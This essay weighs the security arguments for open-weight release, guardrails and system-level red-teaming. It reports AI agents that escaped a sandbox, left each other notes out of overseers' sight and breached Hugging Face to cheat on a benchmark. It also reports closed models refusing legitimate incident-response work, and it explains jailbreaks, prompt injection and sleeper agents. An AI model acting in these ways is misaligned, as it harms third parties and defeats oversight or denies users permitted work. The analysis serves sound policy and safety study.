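# Open release of frontier AI models and system-level red-teaming: the security arguments for and against

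## Open weights, guardrails and red-teaming explained

Open release of an AI model means publishing its weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves, for anyone to download, run and alter. Several companies now do this with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day. Others keep the weights private and offer access only through an app or a programming interface. Supporters of open release argue that it makes AI more secure because many more people can study the models and use them to build defences. Critics argue that developers cannot recall published weights, and that anyone who has them can remove the protections against harmful use.

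The dispute matters in practice because open models are capable. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that by September 2026 they trailed the best closed models by a little over four months, based on the length of the tasks models can complete. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, advocates openness, but it draws on outside measurements, and the research institute Epoch AI also puts the gap at about four months.

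### What weights are

A language model turns text into numbers, passes them through a long series of multiplications and additions, and turns the result back into text. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. They start out more or less arbitrary, and training adjusts them to bring the outputs closer to what the developer wants. Mistral Large 4, the largest model from the French company Mistral, has about a trillion weights.

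A model's weights hold everything it has learned, including its knowledge of chemistry and French and its tendency to refuse certain requests. The model contains no separate set of rules that a developer could lock before releasing the rest. Someone who has the weights can change the model's behaviour by training it a little further on examples they choose, a process called fine-tuning.

*Beyond Release*, by Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), points out that a user who has a model's weights still needs computing infrastructure to run them, which is expensive for the largest models. All the examples in the model card of Mistral Large 4 use eight graphics processors, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. A company or a university can rent such a machine, but a hobbyist with a laptop has to use a smaller model. According to Mozilla, the best open model that fits on a single server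 scores ten points below the top of a common capability index, and the best that fits on a single graphics processor scores 23 points below it.

### Degrees of access

There are several intermediate steps between total secrecy and total openness. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) set out six levels. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, uses seven, and the table follows it. Most of the current models in the table come from the comparison that Amazon (2026) published on 1 December with its own model Ergo. The example in the last row comes from the earlier *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

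| Level of access | What an outsider can do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing; the developer uses the model internally | Flamingo (Google) |
| Hosted access | Use the model in one app or website | Midjourney v7 |
| Programming interface (API) | Send requests from their own software | Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic), GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) |
| API with fine-tuning | Also adapt the model, on the provider's machines | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
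| Open weights | Download, run and modify the model | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot), GLM 5.3 (Z.ai), Mistral Large 4, Ergo (Amazon), Muse Spark Open (Meta) |
| Weights, data and code, with licence limits | Also study and repeat the training, within the licence | BLOOM (BigScience) |
| Fully open | The same, with no limits on use | GPT-NeoX (EleutherAI) |

People usually call the first four levels "closed". By Mozilla's count, the four highest-scoring models on testing firm Artificial Analysis's index on 1 September 2026 were closed, and the next four were open. Some companies offer both kinds. Google charges by the token (a fragment of text) for Gemini 4 Carbon, which led a popular leaderboard in late November according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), and also publishes the weights of its Gemma models. Meta likewise sells Muse Wonder and gives away Muse Spark Open.

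The press often loosely calls any downloadable model "open source". The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires much more in version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition. Users must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers may withhold data they cannot share, but they must still describe it. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases against this standard and found that none included the required description of the data. A Swiss public consortium has gone further and released the weights, data and training code of a national model. Mistral Large 4 also falls short on the licence,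 because anyone who wants to offer it to others as a service needs a commercial licence from Mistral, according to news.at.

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger et al., 2023) observes that the benefits and risks of a release depend on which components the developer makes public. The weights are enough to run, alter and misuse a model, but an outside auditor trying to find out why it behaves as it does would often want the data and training code too. Releasing only the weights therefore creates most of the risk but provides only part of the promised transparency.

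A developer can move a model down the table but not back up. Mistral opened a preview of Mistral Large 4 through its API on 6 October 2026 and published the weights of an improved version on 29 October. During those three weeks it could have withdrawn the model. Since then it has only been able to ask hosting platforms such as Hugging Face to delete their copies. Bengio and colleagues think such removals delay many casual users, but a motivated person can still find a copy stored or uploaded elsewhere.

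### Guardrails inside the model and around it

A guardrail is any measure meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Some guardrails are a matter of training, and so live in the weights. Bengio and colleagues describe several:

- Developers can leave dangerous material, such as certain virology papers, out of the training data.
- They can train the model on human feedback to decline harmful requests (refusal training).
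- They can collect attacks that have worked and train the model to resist them (adversarial training).
- They can try to suppress a specific ability after the model has acquired it (unlearning).

System-level safeguards work from outside the model. Filters can screen its inputs and outputs. Staff or software can monitor accounts for signs of abuse and close them. Certain actions can require a person's approval, and a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, can limit what the system can access.

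Mistral's products include both kinds. In *Mistral Large 4 (Le Chonk) is now open weight* (2026), Mistral reports that the model refuses 96.6% of malicious requests about cyberattacks on average, against 94% for Kimi K3 and 51% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. These are the company's own measurements of the weights as shipped, before anyone has modified them. Mistral's *Moderation & Guardrailing* describes a filter that API customers can add, which checks each request before it reaches the model and blocks it if it breaks the customer's rules. The filter runs separately on Mistral's servers, so people who download the weights do not get it. According to iXBT's *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026), Mistral warned that teams hosting the model themselves must put their own protections in place. The company offers a small open-weight safety classifier for this purpose, but *Policy-based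 content moderation with Shieldstral* says it is for self-hosting only, so it has no effect unless whoever hosts the main model also runs the classifier.

A developer that publishes a model's weights can still operate every guardrail on its own servers, but none on copies that others run. Moonshot, for example, publishes the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro and also sells access by the token. It can filter and monitor its paying customers' use and ban them, just as OpenAI can. Downloaded copies keep their refusal training, but the developer can no longer repair it there, since a corrected version helps only those who choose to install it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) sums up the case for controlled interfaces, which goes back to the governance researcher Toby Shevlane, in terms of three powers: the developer can enforce its policies, monitor use and revoke access. The developer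 loses all three over downloaded copies and is left with the licence, which restrains only people who choose to follow it.

A cloud company that serves an open model to its own customers can still filter content and ban users as well as any developer. But no one oversees a person who runs the model on a private or rented machine. That person can also try to remove the refusals built into the weights, which Bengio and colleagues judge to be much easier with an open-weight model than with a closed one.

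### Red-teaming a model and red-teaming a system

Red-teaming means attacking a model or system with permission to find its weaknesses. The findings depend heavily on which target the testers attack. Testers often report the result as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve their goal under stated conditions.

When a company gives its staff a chatbot for questions about office matters, red-teaming the chatbot is roughly the same as red-teaming a model. The red team types in requests that the chatbot should refuse, in many phrasings and several languages, and counts how often it complies. The worst outcome is that the chatbot shows a harmful answer to the person who asked for it.

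A few months later the company connects the same chatbot to each employee's mailbox and to a web browser. The chatbot has become an agent, a system that acts through tools. Its weights have not changed, so the earlier results still hold within their scope. But now anyone who can send an email or put up a web page can place text in front of the model, and the model can send messages, delete files and fill in forms. The red team has to find out whether a stranger's email can cause the agent to send confidential correspondence outside the company. That depends on which folders the agent may read, whether it may write to outside addresses, and whether a person has to approve the message first. A test of the model alone would miss these factors because they are not in the weights. System-level red-teaming tests the deployed product together with its tools, permissions, data and users.

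Researchers on the open side of the debate rely on this point. In *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* (2026), Hall reports that Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student in computer science at Cambridge, thinks much of the danger lies in the "harness", the software around a model that turns a chatbot into an agent. Avijit Ghosh, who leads technical policy research at Hugging Face, told Hall that safety increasingly depends on the whole system, particularly permissions and sandboxes. Hugging Face's business is hosting open models, so Ghosh has an interest in this conclusion, but the mailbox example suggests that he has a point.

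### Misuse and hijacking

The mailbox also brings in a different attacker, and a good deal of the debate turns on which attacker people have in mind.

In misuse, the attacker is the user, who asks the model for help with something like fraud or a break-in. If the model refuses, the user may try a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its guardrails forbid. Jailbreaks are plentiful. Bengio and colleagues cite one project that gathered over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models from volunteers and other contributors.

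In hijacking, the user is the victim. A third party hides instructions in an email, web page or document, and the system reads them while working and acts on them against the user's interests. This attack is called prompt injection. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term, complained in a March 2024 post, "Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing" (Willison, 2024), that people kept confusing the two. His definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, distinguish the attacks by their targets. Jailbreaking targets the model's own safety measures, whereas prompt injection targets an application and works because the application combines trusted instructions from its developer with untrusted text from elsewhere. The name alludes to SQL injection, an old attack in which a database treats text from a web form as a command.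 Willison's definition also covers a user who turns an application against its developer, but with agents the greater worry is text from a third party.

The two threats need different defences. A guardrail against misuse has to detect harmful requests, but a hijacker rarely needs a request that looks harmful. Forwarding ten messages to a certain address is routine if the mailbox's owner asks for it, and theft if the instruction came from a stranger. A model that refused every request that looked harmful could still be hijacked this way. Permission limits and approval steps protect a user from outsiders, but they don't restrain a user who set them up and can switch them off.

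| | Misuse: the user is the attacker | Hijacking: a third party attacks the user |
|---|---|---|
| Closed weights | Refusal training, filters and account monitoring. The developer operates all of them and can update them. | Training to ignore injected instructions, which the developer maintains. Permission limits, sandboxes and approval steps, which whoever builds the application operates. |
| Open weights | Refusal training, for as long as the holder leaves it in place. Nobody operates it. If a cloud company hosts the model, that company can add filters and bans. | Whatever resistance the developer trained in before release. Permission limits, sandboxes and approval steps, which the person or firm that deploys the model operates. |

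The bottom row of the table shows why openness matters more when the attacker deploys the model than when the attacker hijacks someone else's. People who deploy an open model stand to lose if it is hijacked, so they have every reason to run good protections, though not always the skill. If the deployer is the attacker, nobody is left to run the safeguards.

Closed weights can be stolen. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025, but they cite research that casts doubt on whether AI data centres could withstand the best-resourced attackers. An AI system can also do damage without a human attacker. Hall recounts how an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test in the summer of 2026 and infiltrated Hugging Face. Sandboxes and permissions are relevant to such cases too, no matter who holds the weights.

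### Three claims to test

Supporters of open release claim that it makes AI more secure overall. This is true only if open weights help defenders more than they help attackers, who get the same files. Bengio and colleagues accept that a wider pool of researchers makes it more likely, but not certain, that someone will find a flaw. They add that malicious actors may study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

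A more radical claim, that guardrails do little for safety, is too broad to assess as stated. It is more useful to ask how much time, money and skill it takes to get past a given guardrail, how many would-be attackers give up first, and how much the guardrail hinders legitimate work.

The remaining claim is that security belongs at the level of the whole system. This looks plausible from the outset for hijacking, and it can be tested by checking whether deployed apps, browsers and robots withstand attack once their makers have added system-level protections. For misuse of a downloaded model, the claim has a problem that testing can't fix, because the attacker controls the whole system.

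## The argument for open release and full transparency

On 24 July 2026 a group of technology companies published an open letter urging the United States government not to restrict open-weight models. The Trump administration was debating how to respond to Chinese open models, which had improved quickly and become popular. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) contains the letter and the list of signatories. By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed, including the chipmakers Nvidia, AMD and Intel, the cloud companies Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and the model developers Meta and Mistral. OpenAI signed after the letter's first release. According to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026), Microsoft steered the project.

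Much of the letter concerns prices, competition and American leadership. The security case takes up two paragraphs and rests on three premises:

- Many examiners find more flaws than a few. If anyone can download a model, a broad community can study its behaviour, find weaknesses and develop safeguards.
- Closed models can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. Attackers can also breach or misuse them, so keeping the weights private does not make a model safe.
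- A few closed providers are single points of failure. When many organisations depend on the same handful of companies, a fault at one of them affects all its customers at once.

The signatories conclude that openness "may be one of the most important paths to AI safety and security" and that policymakers should avoid premature restrictions. They also claim that defenders need models as capable as those attackers have. Whether defenders have such models depends partly on when they get access.

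They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". The developer loses control of the weights on release, and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They do not think these risks justify a ban. But the three premises are about finding flaws and surviving failures, and better flaw-finding does little to stop people who modify a model on purpose, which is the source of the conceded risk.

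A recent example supports the premise about single points of failure. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reports that Anthropic and the White House disagreed in the summer of 2026 about how serious a security vulnerability was. The government imposed export controls, and Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models went offline for nearly three weeks. A customer running downloaded weights could have kept working. The fact that nobody can recall open weights, which critics raise as an objection, would have protected the user in this case.

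Open models can become single points of failure too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers who build on an open model inherit its flaws. If thousands of companies use the same popular model, a weakness in it affects all of them, and nobody can repair every copy at once. Having several independent models to choose from, open or closed, protects against this.

Closed models can fail, and Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* cites OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face as an example. It is less clear that open release would have helped, because the models were being tested inside the company, and even a developer committed to openness tests its models before publishing them. Outside scrutiny of the test would have addressed the problem more directly.

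### Kerckhoffs's principle and the disclosure of flaws

The premise about many examiners comes from computer security, where specialists have long distrusted "security by obscurity", or protecting a system by hiding how it works. Red Hat, a signatory that sells open-source software, appeals directly to this tradition.

*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) traces the tradition to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who published six principles for military ciphers in 1883. Under the one now named after him, a cipher must stay secure even if the enemy captures the machine and learns its design. Only the key has to stay secret, and users can change it. The mathematician Claude Shannon later put the idea more briefly: "The enemy knows the system being used."

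Hall and colleagues admit that hiding a design helps a little, because attackers first have to work out what they are facing. But they object to relying on secrecy, because it can give a system's owners a false sense of safety, and decades of experience suggest that it tends to weaken designs indirectly. They add that the security community's preference for transparency does not require anyone to publish every detail.

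Applied to AI, Kerckhoffs's principle doesn't fully support the signatories' argument. If a company runs a model behind a filter on its own servers, the principle implies that the filter should still work when attackers know its design. The company then has little reason to hide the design from outside testers, but the principle doesn't require it to give up control of the servers. Publishing the weights would end its exclusive control over how people use the model, and *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) attributes many of the risks of open release to that loss of control. The principle also poses a problem for closed developers, because someone may steal their weights, and a safety plan that would fail after a theft depends on secrecy.

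Security researchers have also argued for decades about what to do after finding a flaw. In the late 1980s and 1990s, they shared flaws through mailing lists such as Bugtraq. Under full disclosure, the finder publishes everything immediately. Many people worried that criminals would use the information before anyone had a fix. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the developer privately and waits to publish so that there is time for repairs.

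Hall and colleagues report that the security community now widely regards the coordinated approach as best practice. The private stage protects users, and the later publication informs everyone affected and teaches other designers what to avoid. Never publishing the flaw is a poor substitute, since an attacker may find it independently.

Coordinated disclosure only works if someone can both fix the flaw and deliver the fix. The company that hosts a closed model can update it for every user at once. With an open model, some people will keep running the old copy, and publishing the flaw after a delay exposes them much as full disclosure would.

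### BT6 and the dispute over Anthropic's challenge

The signatories ask for freedom to publish weights. BT6, a collective of hackers who test AI systems, also wants companies to publish red-teaming data, meaning the attacks testers try and the responses they get. Its leader, who uses the name Pliny the Liberator, and his colleague John V explained their position in *Jailbreaking AGI* (2025), a Latent Space podcast interview. According to the interview's page, the group has 28 members and an ethos of "radical transparency".

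Pliny's main argument is that no laboratory employs enough researchers to explore everything a large model might do. Laboratories therefore depend on outsiders, who make faster progress when they can see each other's results. He also thinks that people who contribute attacks deserve to see what their work produced. According to John V, several AI security start-ups copy material from the group's public forum, which has about 40,000 members, to build their own guardrails. If so, publication has helped some defenders, though attackers can read the same forum. (Pliny also considers guardrails largely useless for safety, but the case for publishing data does not depend on that.)

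The disagreement with Anthropic began on 3 February 2025, when the company invited the public to attack a version of Claude protected by new filters on its inputs and outputs. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the challenge, in which participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. The company was looking for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that worked on all eight.

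Pliny says he had passed about four levels when the interface stopped giving him new questions. He resubmitted an old answer, and the system advanced him through the remaining levels to the final message. He described the fault publicly and posted a video. By his account, Anthropic acknowledged and fixed the bug, said that its servers showed no winner, and invited people to try again. He would have had to start over and saw no reason to. He asked whether Anthropic would publish the data it was collecting from unpaid volunteers, and refused to continue unless it did. On 5 February the company announced prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Pliny did not take part, and says that Anthropic never released the data.

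Anthropic's purpose was to stress-test the filters before using them in its products, and the test worked. The company counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 exchanges and about 3,700 hours of effort. The filters held for five days. Four people then passed all eight levels, one of them using what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000, more than it had promised.

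VentureBeat reported on the day the challenge opened that a single jailbreak had to work on every level. This counts against the suggestion, made by one of the podcast's hosts, that Anthropic had changed the rules later by insisting on this. Pliny replied that the rule was unclear, because the inputs change from question to question and an attack may run over several messages. Applying the rule did take some judgement. On 9 February, according to The Decoder, Anthropic's Jan Leike announced that one person had passed every level but nobody had found a universal jailbreak. Four days later the company recognised one universal jailbreak and called another borderline.

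Pliny also complained that the automated grader produced many false positives and false negatives. Anthropic found that the grader had refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% on the fourth question, and that rerunning it would have changed 0.26% of all outcomes. These figures suggest a much smaller problem than he described, but outsiders cannot check them without the data, which is the strongest point in BT6's favour.

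There are good reasons not to publish everything. A winning transcript contains both the attack and the detailed answer about chemical weapons that it produced. Anthropic could have removed those answers or released only failed attempts, although even these might help the next attacker avoid methods that don't work. It did publish a broad outline of the strategies that worked.

BT6's demand is also more moderate than its slogan. Pliny accepts that companies may publish after a delay and may keep some data from a direct enemy, which is close to coordinated disclosure. Anthropic's current terms are further from coordinated disclosure. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, but participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may not reveal a jailbreak without Anthropic's consent even after the company has fixed it, while Anthropic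 may publish whatever they submit. The company has some excuse for this secrecy, because a jailbreak that no longer works on Claude may still work on a competitor's model. That would justify a longer delay and a warning to other developers, but it is harder to see why it would justify an indefinite veto.

BT6 does not always practise full transparency itself. John V describes the group as "open source up until we can't be", because it will accept confidentiality when that is the only way to test a new system. BT6 also promises "total discretion" on *Frontier AI Red Team*, the page where it advertises its services to laboratories, companies and governments.

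The challenge also offers some evidence that having many examiners helps. In Anthropic's earlier private test, 183 people spent over 3,000 hours on a prototype without finding a universal jailbreak. The larger public group found one within a week. The comparison is rough, since the two systems differed and the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. None of the participants had the weights, so a company can get a good deal of outside scrutiny by letting people attack a closed model, though the attackers cannot look inside it.

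### Where the comparison with software breaks down

The benefit of inspecting a system depends on how much of it people can understand. A programmer who reads a program's source code may notice that it never checks a password, and can point to the line responsible. But nobody can read a large model's weights and tell how it will respond to a request.

*Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) gives the example of a model that overuses the word "delve", which it may do because its training text contained a lot of formal Nigerian English. Outsiders can notice the overuse, but without the training data they can only guess at its cause, and the same would be true of a more dangerous behavior.

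Access to the weights is still useful. flyingpenguin's blog post *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* replies that every method for detecting a deliberately planted flaw needs some kind of access. Researchers can compare two versions of the weights, or examine the intermediate numbers a model produces as it works. The post cites an Anthropic experiment with "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave on a hidden cue. A detector that examined the intermediate numbers scored above 99% on a standard measure of how well it separated misbehaviour from normal behaviour.

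The experiment shows that inspection can work, but Anthropic had planted the misbehaviour itself and knew what to look for. It was also examining its own models, so it didn't need to publish them. A developer could give selected auditors the same access, but if it publishes a model, it can no longer choose who inspects it.

*Turning Open Source AI Insecurity up to 11 with RC1*, a post on the Open Source Initiative's forum, compares weights released without training data to old freeware, which people could run for free without seeing the source code. Most open releases leave out the training data, so the scrutiny that the signatories promise would often have to be done without it.

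The missing training data also makes it harder to verify where a model came from. Programmers can rebuild many open-source programs from the published code and check that the result matches the distributed version. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) explains that this discourages developers from distributing a program that differs from its published code. Outsiders cannot repeat a model's training without the data, and even with it they would need enormous computing power.

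Outsiders can also repair open-source software more fully than a model released only as weights. In open-source projects, they often write the improvements themselves. Nobel and colleagues give the example of Intel and AMD, which contribute code to Linux so that it runs well on their chips. Everyone who uses Linux benefits. Dissatisfied developers can also take the code in a new direction, as Apple did when it built the foundations of macOS on existing open-source work. With only the weights, outsiders can fine-tune a model, but they cannot retrain it from scratch or change its basic design. If fixing a flaw requires either, they may have to ask the original developer to do it, much like the customers of a closed company.

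When a software fix exists, well-established channels such as app stores and automatic updates can deliver it, and most patches change only a few lines. People who have adapted an old version of a model may have to repeat that work on the new one.

For security, the most important difference between software and open models is who a flaw harms. *Can Open Be Too Open?* notes that a software vulnerability usually harms whoever runs the software, including a service provider's customers. The people best placed to install a fix therefore have a strong reason to do so. An attacker running an open model has no such reason to install one.

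Even in ordinary software, open source improves security only if people study the code and developers fix the bugs promptly, according to the security specialist Bruce Schneier, whom Hall and colleagues cite. Hall and colleagues also cite the argument that those who profit from open-source software lack a matching incentive to maintain it.

The comparison is therefore strongest for the ordinary code around a model and for tests of its behaviour. Many people can run such tests, compare results and warn others. It is weakest for deep repairs and deliberate misuse. Advocates of full transparency may not welcome the suggestion by Nobel and colleagues that withholding the data could reduce misuse, since it limits what anyone, including bad actors, can build from the weights.

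### The argument from concentration of power

Some supporters of open weights care more about who controls the technology than about finding flaws. If AI becomes essential to work and public life, and people can get it only from a few companies, those companies will decide who may use it and for what. A government could also pressure those companies. People who have their own copy of a capable model are less exposed to the companies' decisions and to government pressure on them.

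Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), an essay from a blog widely read by people who worry about AI risk, says the choice between open and closed models could make the difference between "free yeomen" and "corporate serfs". The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, likewise sees open models as a check on top-down control and on government interference with access to information. The weeks when Fable and Mythos were unavailable show that people can lose access to models in practice.

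Part of the reply is that gatekeepers can also cut off users who are planning attacks, which nobody can do once a model's weights are open. Astral Codex Ten accepts both arguments and remains neutral, and it expects governments to restrict open weights after the first serious incident. The essay adds that people could keep their independence without open weights, but would have fewer and harder ways to do so.

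A further objection is that open weights spread power less widely than the argument assumes. People who download a model can use it, but most cannot build its successor. Nobel and colleagues made this point about Meta, which withheld Llama's training data and so kept control over later versions. Meta's licence for Llama 3.2 also required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get its permission. Many users would also depend on a cloud company, instead of a model developer, to run the largest models. If the few developers of strong open models stopped releasing them, everyone else would be left with increasingly outdated models.

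A copy of an openly released model is still useful as it ages, because its owner can keep using it whatever the developer decides, and its existence makes it harder for closed companies to raise prices or impose unpopular conditions. This is a convincing argument that open release protects people against losing access, but a much weaker reason to expect that control over the most advanced systems will be widely shared.

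### What Amodei opposes and what he does not

Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign the letter, according to Axios. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July in *Our position on open-weights models*. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition in at least some uses.

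He also opposed banning American companies from using Chinese open models. Terrorists and hackers are unlikely to operate as legitimate American businesses, so a ban would protect AI companies from competition without addressing the danger.

Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression. That danger exists whether or not the government publishes the model's weights, and he thinks the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret. He therefore wants to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China. He also wants to stop industrial-scale distillation, in which developers train one model on another's outputs, because he says it brings Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier. The letter's signatories defend distillation as a common and legitimate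 technique, but they also object to unlawful copying.

His second fear is that people could misuse models for cyberattacks and biological attacks, and that models could have serious alignment problems, meaning they may pursue aims their makers did not intend. He thinks open weights may carry a higher risk of both because guardrails and monitoring are very difficult to apply to them, and nobody can withdraw them. He would require safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

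His direct disagreement with the letter is narrow. He rejects the idea that open weights *necessarily* make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access *necessarily* helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely. In biology, he worries that a capable model could help someone weaponise a pandemic virus quickly with widely available materials, while vaccines and other defences would take years to deploy even in the best case. That would seriously weaken a general claim that openness favours defence, though it would not count against publishing a model that offers little help with biology.

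Astral Codex Ten finds Amodei's statement ambiguous. He supports open models without dangerous capabilities, but the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking capabilities within a year, so his support could then no longer cover the most useful ones. Amodei answers that tests should establish the risk and that nobody should assume the result in advance. The effect of a testing rule depends on what happens to a model that fails. The rule could bar the developer from publishing that model's weights while leaving open models in general legal.

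### Commercial interests

Almost everyone in this dispute has money at stake. Axios argues that a company's source of income helps predict its position. Nvidia sells chips, so it benefits from every additional model people run. Three days after the letter appeared, Nvidia and more than 25 other companies launched the Open Secure AI Alliance to promote open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out computers on which customers can run open models. Start-ups that build products on other companies' models want those models to be cheap.

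Anthropic has the opposite incentive. It sells access to closed models and is preparing to offer its shares to the public, and cheap alternatives could reduce its profits. Amodei denies that he wants to protect the business. His opposition to a ban on Chinese models is some evidence for this, since a ban would have removed competitors. But his proposals on chips and distillation would hold competitors back, even if his security reasons for them are sincere.

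Google and OpenAI signed although both offer mostly closed models. Signing committed them to very little, because the letter asks the government to fund computing power and shared resources and to avoid early restrictions on open models, but does not ask any company to publish its best weights. OpenAI is also preparing a share offering and has as much reason as Anthropic to fear cheap open competitors, so financial interest alone does not explain why OpenAI signed and Anthropic did not.

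## The argument for removing guardrails

Pliny and John V wanted more from Anthropic than its data. In the same Latent Space interview, which came out in December 2025, they argued that guardrails are mostly wasted effort. They gave three reasons:

- Someone always gets past them. Developers have to anticipate every possible input to systems that keep growing, while an attacker needs only one that works. Pliny calls this "fighting against infinity".
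- A blocked attacker can use another model. Pliny expects any experienced attacker to switch very quickly, and open models are close behind the closed ones.
- Guardrails harm everyone else. They get in the way of researchers and, in Pliny's view, make models less capable and less creative. He thinks that developers who care less about guardrails get better benchmark results from models of a given size.

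They conclude that safety work belongs in "meatspace", the physical world, and security work in the system around the model. For biological weapons, for instance, this could mean controlling who can buy dangerous materials instead of what a chatbot will explain. When BT6 finds that an agent could leak a credit card number, it recommends changing the surrounding system before retraining the model. Pliny grants that guardrails help companies with public relations and corporate customers, but he sees little connection between guardrails and real safety.

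Each reason supports a weaker conclusion than removing guardrails. If someone always gets past a guardrail, nobody should rely on it alone, and developers need other ways to notice and stop misuse. The guardrail may still be worth having if it stops or delays enough attackers.

One company's guardrail prevents little harm when people can switch to an equally capable model without one. This argument doesn't apply when the alternative is less capable, and it could equally justify asking every developer to add guardrails. The burden on legitimate users is a reason to make guardrails more accurate, or to exempt people who can show that their work is legitimate. It would justify removing guardrails only if it outweighed the harm they prevent.

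The first two reasons are also hard to reconcile. An attacker who can always get past a guardrail quickly has no need to switch models, so if attackers do switch, the guardrail must have been hindering them.

Some guardrails, such as filters and account monitoring, are already part of the system around the model. Pliny dislikes filters as much as refusal training, but his advice to work on that system gives no reason to exclude filters from it.

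### The Hugging Face intrusion

The best evidence that guardrails burden legitimate users comes from an attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's own agents carried it out.

OpenAI used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, to measure how well two of its models could find and exploit software flaws. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model trained to be highly persistent. To see their full ability, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking and relied on a sandbox to keep the agents off the internet. It later described what went wrong in a technical report. The research model did most of the damage.

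The sandbox's weak point was a server that supplied the agents with software packages. In May, agents in training runs began using it to leave each other notes, and in late June agents took control of it. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. The server went down on 4 July. OpenAI fixed the known flaws and resumed testing on 7 July, and the next day agents used another previously unknown flaw in the same software to reach the internet.

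The agents were looking for answers to the ExploitGym tasks. ExploitGym includes 198 tasks that no model has ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their improvised message board. The agents guessed that Hugging Face might host the solutions. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's later timeline, which describes the entire intrusion as an attempt to cheat on the test.

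The agents found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online and combined them with flaws in the company's systems. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of the production workers that process users' datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face noticed the attack with the help of AI tools that sort its security alerts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reports unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with public models. The company did not yet know who was responsible. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and announced it the next day.

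The attack had left a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face wanted AI models to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoys. It first sent the material, which included real attack commands and malicious code, to leading closed models through their APIs. The models' guardrails blocked it because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused a large part of the work.

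Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Because the model ran in-house, the analysis did not send the attacker's data or the stolen credentials outside the company.

Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an incident, but adds that this "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". That is a reasonable reading of its own experience. Defenders needed an alternative and an open model provided one, which is a point in favour of open release, but it doesn't follow that Anthropic should offer everyone an unguarded Fable.

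David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, went further and saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). His argument is persuasive for work that open models do equally well, which seems to include reading attack logs, but it does not cover tasks that only the strongest closed models can do. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, more carefully argues that policymakers should check whether American models are useful to defenders in practice instead of assuming it.

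OpenAI had switched off the models' guardrails itself and relied on the system around them for containment, but that system failed. Hugging Face, which did not yet know this, complained that the attacker "was bound by no usage policy" and suspected either a jailbroken closed model or an unrestricted open one.

OpenAI says the filters in its products would have flagged the activity. In its preliminary experiments, the instructions and software from its coding product Codex cut the models' tendency to attack out-of-scope systems by more than 99%. OpenAI ran these experiments after the event and has an interest in the result. Still, if the figure is even roughly right, Pliny is wrong that guardrails have little to do with real safety.

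### How often guardrails refuse legitimate work

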